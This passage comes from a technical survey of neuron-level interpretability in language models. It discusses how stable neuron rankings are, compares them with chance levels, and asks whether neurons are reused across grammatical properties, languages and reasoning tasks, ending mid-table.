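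When runs disagree, combining them is sometimes better than choosing one. Kuncheva made a final selection from ten runs either by adding up each feature's ranks or by taking the run with the lowest error. Usually, adding the ranks worked better when the stability index was at least 0.5, and taking the best run worked better when it was lower. This pattern held in eight of ten comparisons, but she described the experiment as exploratory, and it used small datasets and a simple classifier.

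### What to report

A report on the stability of a neuron ranking should let readers judge the agreement without rerunning the experiment. The steps below cover the main sources of error.

1. State what stayed fixed: the model, the layers, the ranking method, the label set and the penalties. If an automatic search chose the penalties, say whether it ran again on each sample.
2. Rank the neurons on at least 20 bootstrap samples of whole sentences or documents, and preferably on 100. Use several probe seeds on each sample, and report the variation from the two sources separately.
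3. Give the number of shared neurons, the number expected by chance, and the Nogueira estimator with its 95 per cent interval, for several values of $k$.
4. If the ranking spans several layers, repeat the calculation against random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Add a comparison with rankings from shuffled labels.
5. If the order matters, use rank-biased overlap with a value of $p$ chosen in advance. Do not rely on a correlation over the whole list.
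6. Group near-duplicate neurons and measure stability again for the groups, with a chance level that reflects their number and sizes.
7. Report the accuracy of every selected set next to that of random sets of the same size.
8. Publish how often each neuron was in the top-k set, so that others can restrict a comparison between tasks to the neurons that recur.

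## Reuse across linguistic properties, languages and classification tasks

Once we know how much the ranking for a single task varies between samples, we can compare rankings for different tasks. Most researchers who have done this for grammatical labels, languages and text-classification datasets found more shared neurons than chance would produce. The overlap ranges from barely above chance to 70 neurons in 100, and much of that range comes from the choice of ranking method.

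### Grammatical labels in one model

Durrani and colleagues concluded that each of XLNet's top neurons tends to serve a single label, while those of BERT and the two ELMo models serve several. They inferred this from the length of each label's list of neurons and did not compare the neurons themselves. BERT and XLNet both needed about 400 neurons for part-of-speech tagging, but the ranking picked far fewer for each label in XLNet. If label $l$ has a list of $m_l$ neurons, and the lists together contain $N$ different neurons, then

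$$\text{average number of labels per neuron} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_l m_l$$

With 44 labels and 400 different neurons across their lists, each neuron would be listed for about one label on average if each list had 9 neurons, and for about five if each had 45.

Differences in the strength of the probe's penalties do not explain why XLNet's lists were shorter. A strong L1 penalty shortens the lists and a strong L2 penalty lengthens them, but Durrani and colleagues used the same strengths for BERT and XLNet in three of their four tasks. In the fourth, chunking, XLNet had the stronger L2 penalty, which should have made its lists longer. Equal strengths can still have different effects if one model's activations are larger. Doubling every activation halves the weights a probe needs, which halves the L1 penalty and quarters the L2 penalty. Rescaling all neurons to the same variance before training the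 probe would rule this out.

Neurons shared between labels of the same task are also weak evidence of reuse. In a probe with only two labels, noun and verb, the prediction depends on the difference between their weights, and the L2 penalty makes each neuron's two weights equal and opposite. Every neuron then has the same absolute weight for both labels, so both labels get the same list of neurons, even if each neuron only separates nouns from verbs. The effect is weaker with 44 labels but does not disappear.

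Tasks can share fewer neurons when their top neurons are in different layers. In XLNet and the ELMo models, the top neurons for part-of-speech and semantic tagging are mostly in the lower layers, while those for CCG supertagging are mostly in the last layer. If the same coordinate counts as a different neuron in each layer, sets from different layers have no neurons in common. BERT's top neurons are spread over all layers, so more overlap between tasks is possible.

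In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap directly in seven newer models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each phenomenon, they used a t-test to rank representation neurons by how much larger their absolute activation was on the grammatical sentences, and kept the top 1 per cent. The sets selected from two halves of the data for the same phenomenon shared 63 to 95 per cent of their neurons. With shuffled labels, the overlap was 1.03 per cent, very close to the 1 per cent expected by chance.

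The table shows the average percentage of top neurons that two phenomena share. Determiner–noun agreement covers phrases such as "these keys", subject–verb agreement covers "the keys are", and anaphor agreement covers the choice between words such as "himself" and "herself".

| Type of agreement | Same type | Other types of agreement | Phenomena without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun | 68.9 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
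| Subject–verb | 40.3 | 23.2 | 6.8 |
| Anaphor | 23.1 | 15.3 | 5.7 |

In some other categories that linguists use, phenomena did not share more neurons with each other than with phenomena outside the category. For example, phenomena involving quantifiers shared 2.1 per cent of their neurons with each other and 3.0 per cent with the remaining phenomena. No neuron was in the top 1 per cent for all 67 phenomena, and the most widely shared one, in the model Gemma, was in the top 1 per cent for 52. The results suggest that models reuse neurons within a family of related rules, and they are evidence against a general set of grammar neurons.

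Setting a phenomenon's top neurons to zero lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by an average of 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 for random neurons. The drop varied from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma. This shows that some models use the neurons for the phenomenon they were selected for. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that further interventions are needed to establish how important the shared neurons are.

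### The same property in different languages

Comparing neurons across languages is cleaner because the property can stay the same while the words change. Antverg and Belinkov compared the top 100 of 768 neurons for grammatical number at layer 7 of multilingual BERT. When neurons were ranked with the Probeless method, the Spanish and French sets shared 70 neurons, compared with 13 expected by chance. The chance-corrected overlap is about 0.66.

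The linear ranking was less consistent across languages, and the Gaussian ranking gave almost no overlap. The model and the text were the same each time, so whether two languages appear to use the same neurons depends on the ranking method.

Redundancy among neurons could explain the disagreement. Suppose ten groups of ten near-identical neurons encode grammatical number in both Spanish and French. Probeless would put all 100 neurons in both languages' sets, while a greedy search would start by picking one neuron from each group. If small differences between the samples determine which neuron it picks, the first ten choices for each language would have only one neuron in common on average. Both results would be compatible with the two languages using the same information.

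Probeless may also exaggerate the overlap, because high-variance neurons can score high for almost any label. In XLM-R, every pair of rankings that Antverg and Belinkov compared overlapped at least as much as expected by chance, even for different attributes. They suggest that some neurons encode several attributes, but a few high-variance neurons would produce the same pattern. In multilingual BERT, some pairs overlapped less than expected by chance, so variance is unlikely to account for all of the overlap there.

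Spanish and French are also close relatives. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) studied 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories in the last layer of three multilingual models. They trained a probe on varying subsets of neurons, then greedily selected the 50 most informative neurons for each category in each language. No dictionary form appeared in both the training and test words, so the probe could not succeed by memorising words.

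On average, two languages shared about 10 of their 50 neurons. For models with 768 neurons per layer, chance would give 3.3, so the overlap corrected for chance is only about 0.14. Stańczak and colleagues checked whether each overlap was significant with a permutation test, which estimates how often random sets would share at least as many neurons. They then applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests. The results below are the percentages of language pairs with significant overlap.

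| Category | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40 | 51 | 74 |
| Part of speech | 861 | 4 | 27 | 70 |
| Gender | 378 | 15 | 32 | 19 |
| Tense | 325 | 8 | 23 | 12 |
| Case | 300 | 10 | 18 | 17 |
| Mood | 105 | 0 | 7 | 5 |

For a single pair of languages, 7 shared neurons out of 50 would be significant at the 5 per cent level. Correcting for 666 pairs raises the threshold for the largest overlap to about 12. If the correction was applied separately to each category, rare categories had a lower threshold because they have fewer pairs. Polarity has only three, so its largest overlap would have needed only 8 shared neurons. Its high score of 67 per cent in XLM-R-base, or two pairs out of three, therefore means little.

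Stańczak and colleagues also concluded that larger models share fewer neurons, perhaps because a small model has to reuse them to save space. Eleven of the 14 categories fit this conclusion, but number and part of speech, which provide nearly half of the comparisons, do not. Across all 3,196 comparisons, the overlap was significant in about 30 per cent for XLM-R-base and 42 per cent for XLM-R-large. Part of this increase may come from the test, since random sets of 50 neurons overlap less in the larger model's wider layers. The evidence that size reduces sharing is therefore mixed. Languages with more pre-training data shared more neurons, as did languages from the same branch of a language family.

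Two other studies tested whether models use shared neurons. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) estimated how much individual neurons influence agreement and found that languages share these neurons in autoregressive models, which predict the next word. *Data-driven Cross-lingual Syntax* (2024) found significant overlap among neurons for number agreement in English, German, French, Hebrew and Russian, which peaked in the middle layers. A small set of neurons could detect agreement errors across languages, but their contribution to the models' handling of agreement was "not decisive". Neuron rankings can therefore overlap even when the shared neurons are not mainly responsible for a model's behavior.

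In newer models, the overlap between languages depends on how similar they are. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that English and Russian shared 10.0 per cent of their top agreement neurons in Gemma, compared with 1 per cent expected by chance. English and Chinese shared 2.2 per cent, and most of that overlap came from Chinese classifiers, words that must match the noun they accompany. For Chinese anaphors, the overlap with English agreement was at chance level. Across 57 languages, the overlap for subject–verb agreement rose with syntactic similarity (rank correlation 0.46).

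### How sharing grows during training

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) used public checkpoints of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, to test whether different languages gradually come to use the same neurons during pre-training. They chose 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", collected English sentences with and without each one, and machine-translated them. They then scored every MLP neuron by average precision, which is high when the sentences that activate the neuron most strongly contain the concept.

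The overlap between languages grew during training. By the end, any two languages shared about one sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept, or roughly 83. The smaller BLOOM model has about 100,000 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share two or three. Some of the extra overlap could come from neurons that respond to many concepts. Comparing the top neurons for "earthquake" in Spanish with those for "joy" in French would show how much.

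The neurons shared across languages were concentrated in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Early layers contained many neurons that detected a concept in one language, probably by responding to pieces of words, but few of them detected it in other languages. Late in training, a probe for the language of the text was also less accurate in the middle layers, as would be expected if those layers represent meaning more independently of language.

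Riemenschneider and Frank then tested how the neurons affect generated text. They set the top 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish to their median values on sentences containing that concept, and let the model write from an empty prompt. The model wrote mostly Spanish at step 10,000 and mostly English at step 400,000, so these neurons no longer forced the output into Spanish at the later step. English may just be the model's default, since it is the most common language in BLOOM's training data. When the neurons came from "earthquake", the example texts from both steps were about earthquakes. They counted the languages of the outputs, but gave only examples to support the claim about content.

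Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared finished models instead of checkpoints. They studied 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families in six languages. They define a neuron as a single row or column of a weight matrix, so the term covers more than MLP neurons. A neuron is related to a language if removing it changes the model's output embedding by more than a threshold for every sentence tested. It is shared if it is related to all six languages, and exclusive to a language if it is related to that language but not to all six. A neuron related to five languages is therefore "exclusive" to each of them.

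The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose with each model generation. Within groups of similar models, its correlation with multilingual test scores averaged 0.92. However, some groups contain only three models, such as the seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, and any two quantities that rise with each release will correlate strongly. Removing either shared or exclusive neurons badly damaged the models' predictions, while removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

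This shows that the shared neurons are important, but not that they carry abstract thought. The always-active neuron from the first section would meet the criterion in all six languages, and removing it would damage performance in all six. It would not qualify under Riemenschneider and Frank's score, because its activation does not distinguish sentences about earthquakes from others. Their result is therefore better evidence of a shared feature, even though Chen and colleagues studied more recent models.

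### Skill neurons

In text classification, a whole sentence or document gets one label, such as positive or negative. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked for MLP neurons whose activations predict such labels in the 2019 model RoBERTa. They first used prompt tuning, which puts a few extra vectors in front of the text and trains them while the model's weights stay fixed. They then measured each neuron's activation on these vectors, which act as artificial tokens, instead of on the words.

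The calculation for a two-label task starts with the neuron's average activation on one prompt token over the training set. Whenever the activation on a new text is above that baseline, the neuron "predicts" the positive label. Suppose a neuron is above its baseline on 90 of 100 positive reviews and 20 of 100 negative ones. It then classifies 90 + 80 = 170 of the 200 reviews correctly, an accuracy of 85 per cent. Another neuron with the opposite pattern would have an accuracy of 15 per cent, but it is just as informative, so the method scores it as 85 per cent too. Formally,

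$$\mathrm{Pred}(\mathcal{N}) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\;\max_{p \in P_i}\;\max\big(\mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{N},p),\,1-\mathrm{Acc}(\mathcal{N},p)\big)$$

where $P_1$ to $P_5$ are the prompts from five rounds of tuning with different starting values and data orders. The neuron gets credit for its best prompt token in each round, and the average favours neurons that predict the label every time. Because the formula takes the better of two accuracies and the best of several tokens, even a useless neuron scores somewhat above 50 per cent. For tasks with more labels, Wang, Wen and colleagues split the task into two-way decisions and take equal numbers of neurons from each.

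The neurons with the highest scores are the task's skill neurons. On one sentiment dataset, the best single neuron scored 91.6 per cent, almost as high as the full model with its tuned prompt, which scored 91.8 per cent. The method did less well on tweets, where a classifier using only the top neurons scored 56.0 per cent, compared with 70.0 per cent for the full model.

Wang, Wen and colleagues compared neuron rankings across seven sentiment, topic and inference datasets (inference means judging how the meanings of two texts are related). The rankings were more similar between tasks of the same type, especially in the higher layers. The similarity measure was Spearman correlation over all neurons in a layer, which does not show how many top neurons two tasks share.

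In a second test, Wang, Wen and colleagues added random noise to neurons, starting with those ranked highest for one task, and measured accuracy on another task. Accuracy on tweet sentiment fell much faster with rankings from two film-review sentiment datasets than with rankings from other types of task. They conclude that skill neurons are specific to a type of task. The neurons are reusable across sentiment datasets, but the result gives little support for neurons that serve sentiment, topic and inference tasks alike.

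### What fine-tuning changes

Two findings suggest that skill neurons come from pre-training rather than from prompt tuning, which trains vectors specifically to bring out the label. First, the best neurons still predicted labels much better than guessing when the prompts were random or were ordinary worded prompts that had not been tuned. Second, noise in the skill neurons also damaged models that Wang, Wen and colleagues had adapted with adapter tuning, which inserts small trainable layers, or with BitFit, which trains only the offsets in the network.

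Both methods leave the neurons' input and output weights unchanged from pre-training, so they must largely use what those neurons already compute. The results are good evidence that different ways of adapting a model draw on the same neurons. They do not show what happens in full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. Full fine-tuning might change a neuron's function or move information about grammar to another layer. Training the same probe on the model before and after fine-tuning would reveal such a move if the change were larger than the difference between two fine-tuning seeds.

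*On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (2023) defines skill neurons in relation to the prompts for a particular task, so a neuron's rank depends on the prompts as well as the model. Comparing tasks therefore changes both the texts and the prompts. Ranking the neurons again with the same set of random prompts for every task would separate the effect of the texts from that of the prompts.

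### One shared feature or correlated labels

Two tasks can share top neurons because the model computes one abstract feature and uses it in both, or because the tasks' labels or words tend to occur together in the data. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of past-tense and present-tense verbs, and 90 per cent of the past-tense verbs are in the third person, compared with 50 per cent of the present-tense verbs. A neuron that responds only to the third person can classify tense with an accuracy of (90 + 50)/2 = 70 per cent. It would rank high for both tense and person without carrying any information specific to tense. Balancing the sample so that the third person is equally common in both tenses would reduce the neuron's accuracy on tense to 50 per cent.

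The effect of shared vocabulary is harder to remove. Stańczak and colleagues ensured that no dictionary form appeared in both the training and test words of a language, but Spanish and French can still have similar words and endings. Comparing languages with different scripts is a stricter control. Riemenschneider and Frank found strong similarity among Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which are related but have their own scripts, so shared word pieces cannot fully explain the similarity. They also found a marked divide between languages written in the Latin alphabet and the rest. Their sentences were translations of the same English originals, so names and numbers could still have contributed to the similarity between languages.

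In their study of grammar, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The neurons that responded to these replacements overlapped with the agreement neurons by 13.3 per cent. The overlap between different types of agreement was about 22 to 23 per cent for determiners and verbs, but only 15.3 per cent for anaphors. A shared agreement feature is therefore plausible for determiners and verbs, but the overlap for anaphors is hardly larger than a response to changed words could produce.

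Wang, Wen and colleagues report that skill neurons usually do not respond selectively to keywords, and that changing the words that stand for the labels has little effect on the neurons' scores. This rules out the simplest shortcuts, but their two film-review datasets share a subject and style as well as sentiment labels. A stronger test would be to label the same film reviews for both sentiment and genre, with every combination equally common, and rank the neurons for each task, then rank them for sentiment on a dataset about another subject, such as restaurants. If the model has an abstract sentiment feature, the sentiment rankings should agree more across the two subjects than the sentiment and genre rankings do within the film reviews.

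## Reuse across reasoning and applied tasks in large language models

Spanish and French mark grammatical number in similar ways, so a model might be expected to handle both with some of the same neurons. A neuron that the model uses both to add numbers and to guess how someone feels after losing a competition would be a better candidate for a general-purpose neuron, because those tasks have much less in common. Han and colleagues looked for such neurons in large models and found mostly separate ones for different kinds of reasoning. Other recent studies report hundreds or thousands of neurons that rank high for every task. These findings may not conflict, because the researchers ranked neurons in different ways and kept anywhere from 0.1 to 40 per cent of them.

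### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In the human brain, largely separate networks respond to language, to formal problems such as arithmetic and code, to physical events, and to other people's thoughts and feelings. Han and colleagues tested whether language models are divided in the same way. They assembled 8 language, 20 formal, 9 physical and 9 social tasks, each consisting of paired prompts with different correct answers. In one social task, changing "Ali just won the competition" to "Ali just lost the competition" changes Ali's feeling from joyful to sad. In a physical task, replacing a hollow rubber duck with a heavy iron chain changes the answer from "floats" to "sinks".

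For each task, the top 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons were selected by attribution patching, which estimates how much the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts affects the answer. The Jaccard overlap between these sets of neurons averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different domains. In each of the six models, the overlap was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high within domains as across them.

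Whether 3.0 per cent is a lot depends on what random sets would share. If two random sets each hold a fraction $p$ of $n$ neurons, they share $p^2 n$ neurons on average and together contain about $(2p - p^2)n$, so the expected overlap is

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p^2 n}{(2p-p^2)n} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

At the top 0.1 per cent, two random sets of neurons would overlap by 0.05 per cent, and tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much. In Mistral-Small, the smallest of the six models, each task has 1,311 top neurons. Two random sets of that size would share one or two neurons, while two tasks from different domains share about 80 and two from the same domain about 260. About 94 per cent of a task's top neurons are therefore not shared with a given task from another domain.

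The formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to rank high, but the selected neurons are mostly in the middle and late layers. If all of them came from one quarter of the layers, the chance level would be 0.2 per cent, and 3.0 per cent would still be 15 times that.

The pattern was similar across models. Han and colleagues listed the overlaps of all task pairs in each model and compared the lists with Kendall correlation, which averaged 0.70. If code shares many neurons with arithmetic and few with emotion in one model, the same tends to be true in the others. They also used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based only on the overlaps. The groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Both results compare relations between tasks, so they don't show that the models contain the same neurons.

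### What happens when the neurons change

Han and colleagues tested whether one task's neurons matter for another. They gave a model a problem from the second task and set the first task's neurons to the values they would have on an alternative prompt. For instance, the model might compute 86 + 15 while its subject–verb agreement neurons take their values from 86 + 16. If the model then answers 102, those neurons help it distinguish the two sums.

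Replacing neurons selected for another task in the same domain lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on average, compared with 2.5 points for neurons from a different domain. The table gives the results by domain, and its last two columns show how many points of accuracy the models lost when the domain's neurons took the alternative values.

| Domain | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Loss on the same domain's tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks |
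|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language is the most clearly separate domain. The evidence for a distinct set of social neurons is the weakest, since the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Neurons from the other domains accounted for a 3.7-point loss on the social tasks, almost half the loss from the social tasks' own neurons.

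Formal reasoning also dominates the averages. Its 20 tasks form 190 pairs, while the other three domains have 100 in total. Many of the formal pairs are closely related, such as adding two numbers and adding three. Weighting each domain equally lowers the loss within domains from 25.9 to 19.1 points and the overlap from 12.9 to about 11 per cent. The domains are still separate, but less so than in the unweighted averages.

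Like the attribution scores, this kind of replacement misses neurons that have the same value on both prompts, however much the model needs them. Han and colleagues also repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with the neurons set to zero or to their average. Setting language neurons to zero lowered performance on other language tasks by 8.5 points and on tasks in other domains by 0.7. The model therefore does not rely heavily on these language neurons for arithmetic, unless other neurons can take over from them. The experiment cannot reveal general neurons that were not selected using the paired prompts.

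They also show one longer answer, about how heat changes a rubber band. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when its language neurons were set to zero, and wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical reasoning neurons were set to zero. However, this example used the top 5 per cent of neurons, which are much less specific to one domain. When the same model's top 5 per cent were given alternative values, scores on tasks in other domains fell by 16.6 points on average.

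### Whether the prompts explain the groups

Social prompts mention people and feelings, while physical prompts mention objects and materials. A model could therefore use different neurons for the two domains just because the words differ. Han and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

First, they ran the whole procedure on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that can represent the meanings of such words but fails at the reasoning. It got both prompts of a pair right 77 per cent of the time on language tasks, but 3 to 9 per cent on the three kinds of reasoning, where guessing would give 25 per cent. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant. They conclude that the separation between kinds of reasoning depends on a model's ability to do the tasks.

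GPT-2 is a weak control, however. It usually preferred the same answer to both prompts, so its outputs showed little of the contrast that the ranking depends on. The rankings for those tasks may therefore be mostly noise, which would not form groups whatever caused the groups in the larger models. GPT-2 is also so small that its top 0.1 per cent is about 37 neurons, so a single shared neuron gives an overlap of 1.4 per cent. The result shows that the prompts and the method do not produce four groups in every model, but it does not explain why capable models have them.

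In the second, more informative control, Han and colleagues measured how similar the prompts of each pair of tasks were, using four methods that ranged from counting shared words to SBERT, a network that represents the meaning of whole sentences. They then clustered the tasks by those similarities. The SBERT clusters came closest to the four domains, with a Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap.

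They also tried to predict neuron overlap from prompt similarity, measured in four ways, and whether two tasks belong to the same domain. The same-domain variable remained significant with all four measures, but its coefficient was 0.14 with SBERT, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. Similarity in the prompts' meaning therefore accounts for part, but not all, of the grouping.

None of these controls isolates the effect of the prompt's layout. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples followed by a third case. Attribution patching scored neurons only at the last token, just before the model writes its answer, so neurons that handle the template could rank high for all seven tasks. Three of the social tasks use a similar template, which may also inflate the overlap between the physical and social domains.

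Results on arithmetic provide some evidence against this explanation. Han and colleagues posed the same kinds of sum in digits and in words, and the two versions used many of the same neurons even though they look different and have different answer tokens. A full test would pose arithmetic and physical problems in the same template, and each kind of problem in several templates, to check whether the neurons used depend on the problem or the template.

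### Neurons that rank high for every task

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, ranked neurons by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability. This estimates how much that probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. The ranking does not filter out always-active neurons, and the same type of score identified generally important neurons in Wang and colleagues' study of code.

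Onami and colleagues tested seven models on seven tasks. Three tasks were multiple-choice questions about Chinese, American and Swiss law, and the other four were mathematical word problems, medical questions, everyday physical problems and translation. For each task, they selected the top 0.5 per cent of neurons. They counted both MLP neurons and the entries of attention's query, key and value vectors as neurons.

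The table shows how many neurons were in all seven sets. Every pair of tasks shares at least these neurons, so the last column uses the count to give a minimum Jaccard overlap for any pair. The overlap expected by chance for a pair is 0.25 per cent.

| Model | Top neurons per task | In all seven sets | Share of each set (%) | Minimum overlap of any pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 36.9 | 22.6 |
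| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 19.6 | 10.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14.0 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Seven random sets would almost never share even one neuron. In Llama, the expected number of shared neurons is less than one ten-billionth. The sharing in six of the models therefore exceeds what chance would produce. In Llama, the sets for any two tasks overlap at least 90 times as much as random sets would.

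The lack of neurons common to all tasks in GPT-OSS-20B is weak evidence against reuse, because one unusual task is enough to produce this result. The model's top-ranked neurons for PIQA, the physical task, barely overlapped with those for any other task. GPT-OSS-20B answered only 11 per cent of PIQA questions correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing between the two options. The PIQA ranking may therefore reflect the model's failure to answer in the expected form.

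Setting a task's neurons to zero brought the score on that task close to zero in nearly every case, while zeroing the same number of random neurons usually lowered it far less. The effect on other tasks varied between models. In Qwen3-8B, almost every score collapsed whichever task the neurons came from. When Onami and colleagues kept the 316 shared neurons and zeroed only the rest of a task's neurons, performance fell mainly on that task. A small group of shared neurons can therefore make thousands of task-specific neurons look general.

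In Gemma-3-12B, by contrast, zeroing one task's neurons mostly left the other tasks intact. Every task's set includes all 1,310 shared neurons, so each test zeroed them too. The model therefore did not depend on these neurons for all seven tasks, even though they had high scores for all seven.

The scores near zero also make it unclear what the models lost. A model that had forgotten only its physical knowledge would still guess half the PIQA answers correctly, so Llama had probably stopped giving usable answers when its accuracy fell from 83 per cent to zero. Some scores were below chance before any neurons were zeroed, and zeroing random neurons sometimes raised them. Qwen3-8B's score on Swiss law, for example, rose from 14.2 to 43.6 per cent. Many of the important neurons may therefore control the form of the answer.

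Answer format could also explain part of the overlap among the three legal tasks, which Onami and colleagues attribute to legal neurons that work across jurisdictions. In four models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and everyday physics, and all five tasks are multiple choice. But in GPT-OSS-20B, the legal neurons overlapped with those for medicine and for mathematical word problems, which require a written solution, so format is unlikely to explain all of the overlap.

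### A backbone made of whole blocks

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) reports a different kind of sharing. It compares formal and functional language tasks. The formal tasks concern correct form and included subject–verb agreement and plurals of invented words. The functional tasks use language for something else and included recalling capitals and tracking which object is in which box.

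Researchers ranked the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they kept the smallest set of top-ranked connections that preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. For agreement, this set contained 0.71 per cent of the connections on average, and for a task about the colours of objects it contained 3.00 per cent.

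The agreement task uses 0.71 per cent of the connections and the colour task uses 3.00 per cent. Random sets holding fractions $p$ and $q$ of the connections have an expected overlap of $pq/(p+q-pq)$, or about 0.6 per cent for these two tasks. The median overlap between tasks in this study was 11 per cent, well above chance. But two formal tasks overlapped only slightly more than a formal and a functional one, with medians of 15 and 11 per cent. The difference in set sizes also limits the overlap. Even if the colour task used every connection that agreement needs, the overlap would be only 0.71/3.00, or 24 per cent.

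Every task's set of connections involved all of the model's MLP blocks, and most of the connections common to all tasks ran from one MLP block to another. Hanna and colleagues call this shared part an MLP backbone. The presence of every block is unremarkable, because if a block has 1,000 connections, a random 0.71 per cent of all connections would include at least one of them more than 99.9 per cent of the time. It is more interesting that connections between MLP blocks predominate, since the model has far more attention heads than MLP blocks.

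The backbone does not explain most of the overlap. Excluding it cut the sets to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 11 to 10 per cent. These numbers are puzzling if the backbone contains only connections common to all tasks, because any two sets would then share at least half of their connections and overlap by at least a third. Hanna and colleagues may therefore have excluded all connections between MLP blocks, including those that only some tasks used.

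Two tasks can depend on the same MLP block while using different neurons, since each block has thousands of them. Han and colleagues found that the neurons for their four domains were mostly in the same layers but largely distinct, which is consistent with a backbone of shared blocks. Hanna and colleagues also ran a finer analysis, in which a neuron is one coordinate of a component's output, and found generally low overlap between tasks.

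Overlap may also be the wrong measure, because it counts crucial and marginal connections equally. Hanna and colleagues therefore tested how well one task's set of connections could perform another task. They let only those connections work normally and gave the rest values from an alternative prompt. The score is 1 if the set performs as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the model on the alternative prompt.

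The median share of the model's performance recovered was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, but only 0.01 and 0.05 between the two types, depending on which type supplied the connections. The separation was clearer when the test used whole components or single output coordinates. By this measure, formal tasks share something that functional tasks use less, although a typical formal task's set of connections recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task.

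### The most active neurons

Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim of sharing in *SelectInfer*, concluding that a stable core of neurons serves every task. They wanted to run language models on small devices by loading only part of each MLP layer, so they needed to know which neurons are active whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, they ranked MLP neurons by absolute activation and kept the top 40 per cent in each layer for each of three tasks: question answering, summarising and translation. The selected neurons overlapped by 68 to 72 per cent between any two tasks and by about 60 per cent across all three.

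A few paragraphs later, the paper reports a cross-task overlap of 24 to 26 per cent for the top 40 per cent of neurons and presents this as evidence that each task has its own neurons. It gives no formula for overlap and does not explain why this result differs from the first, which was 68 to 72 per cent. If overlap means Jaccard overlap, random sets would score 0.4/1.6, or 25 per cent, so the second result is what chance would produce. If it means the share of one task's neurons that are also in the other task's set, random sets would score 40 per cent, and the second result is below chance. The first result is well above chance under either definition.

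The two results could be reconciled if the lower figure describes the overlap that remains after removing the neurons common to all three tasks. Suppose overlap means the share of a set, each task has a set of 100 neurons, each pair of tasks shares 70, and all three share 60. Removing those 60 leaves each task with 40 neurons, and it shares 10 of them, or 25 per cent, with each of the other tasks. This explanation is a guess, but it shows how the same rankings can support both conclusions.

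Another problem is that the rankings vary with the choice of prompts. When neurons were ranked on different sets of ten prompts from the same task, the top neurons overlapped by 58.6 to 69.5 per cent, depending on the task. The overlap between two different tasks, with 100 prompts each, was about as high or higher. The difference in sample size probably explains some of this, but the comparison provides no evidence that ranking neurons by activation distinguishes between tasks.

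The core is still useful for running a model on a small device. Kabakibo and colleagues loaded 70 per cent of the MLP neurons in most layers, using either their own selection or a random one, and then used an existing method to decide which of the loaded neurons to compute. On a question-answering benchmark, Llama-3.2-3B gave exactly the right answer 11.6 per cent of the time with their selection and 0.3 per cent with the random one. A small device needs the neurons that are always active, including any that output a constant, but those neurons are a confound when we ask whether neurons are reused across tasks.

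### How the cut-off and the filter change the answer

Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with four cut-offs, keeping the models, tasks and scores the same, which shows the effect of the cut-off alone. The chance levels and chance-corrected values in the table below are calculated from their average overlaps. The corrected values use Kuncheva's index, which is 0 for random sets and 1 for identical ones.

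| Neurons kept | Chance (%) | Within domains (%) | Across domains (%) | Across, as a multiple of chance | Corrected, within | Corrected, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
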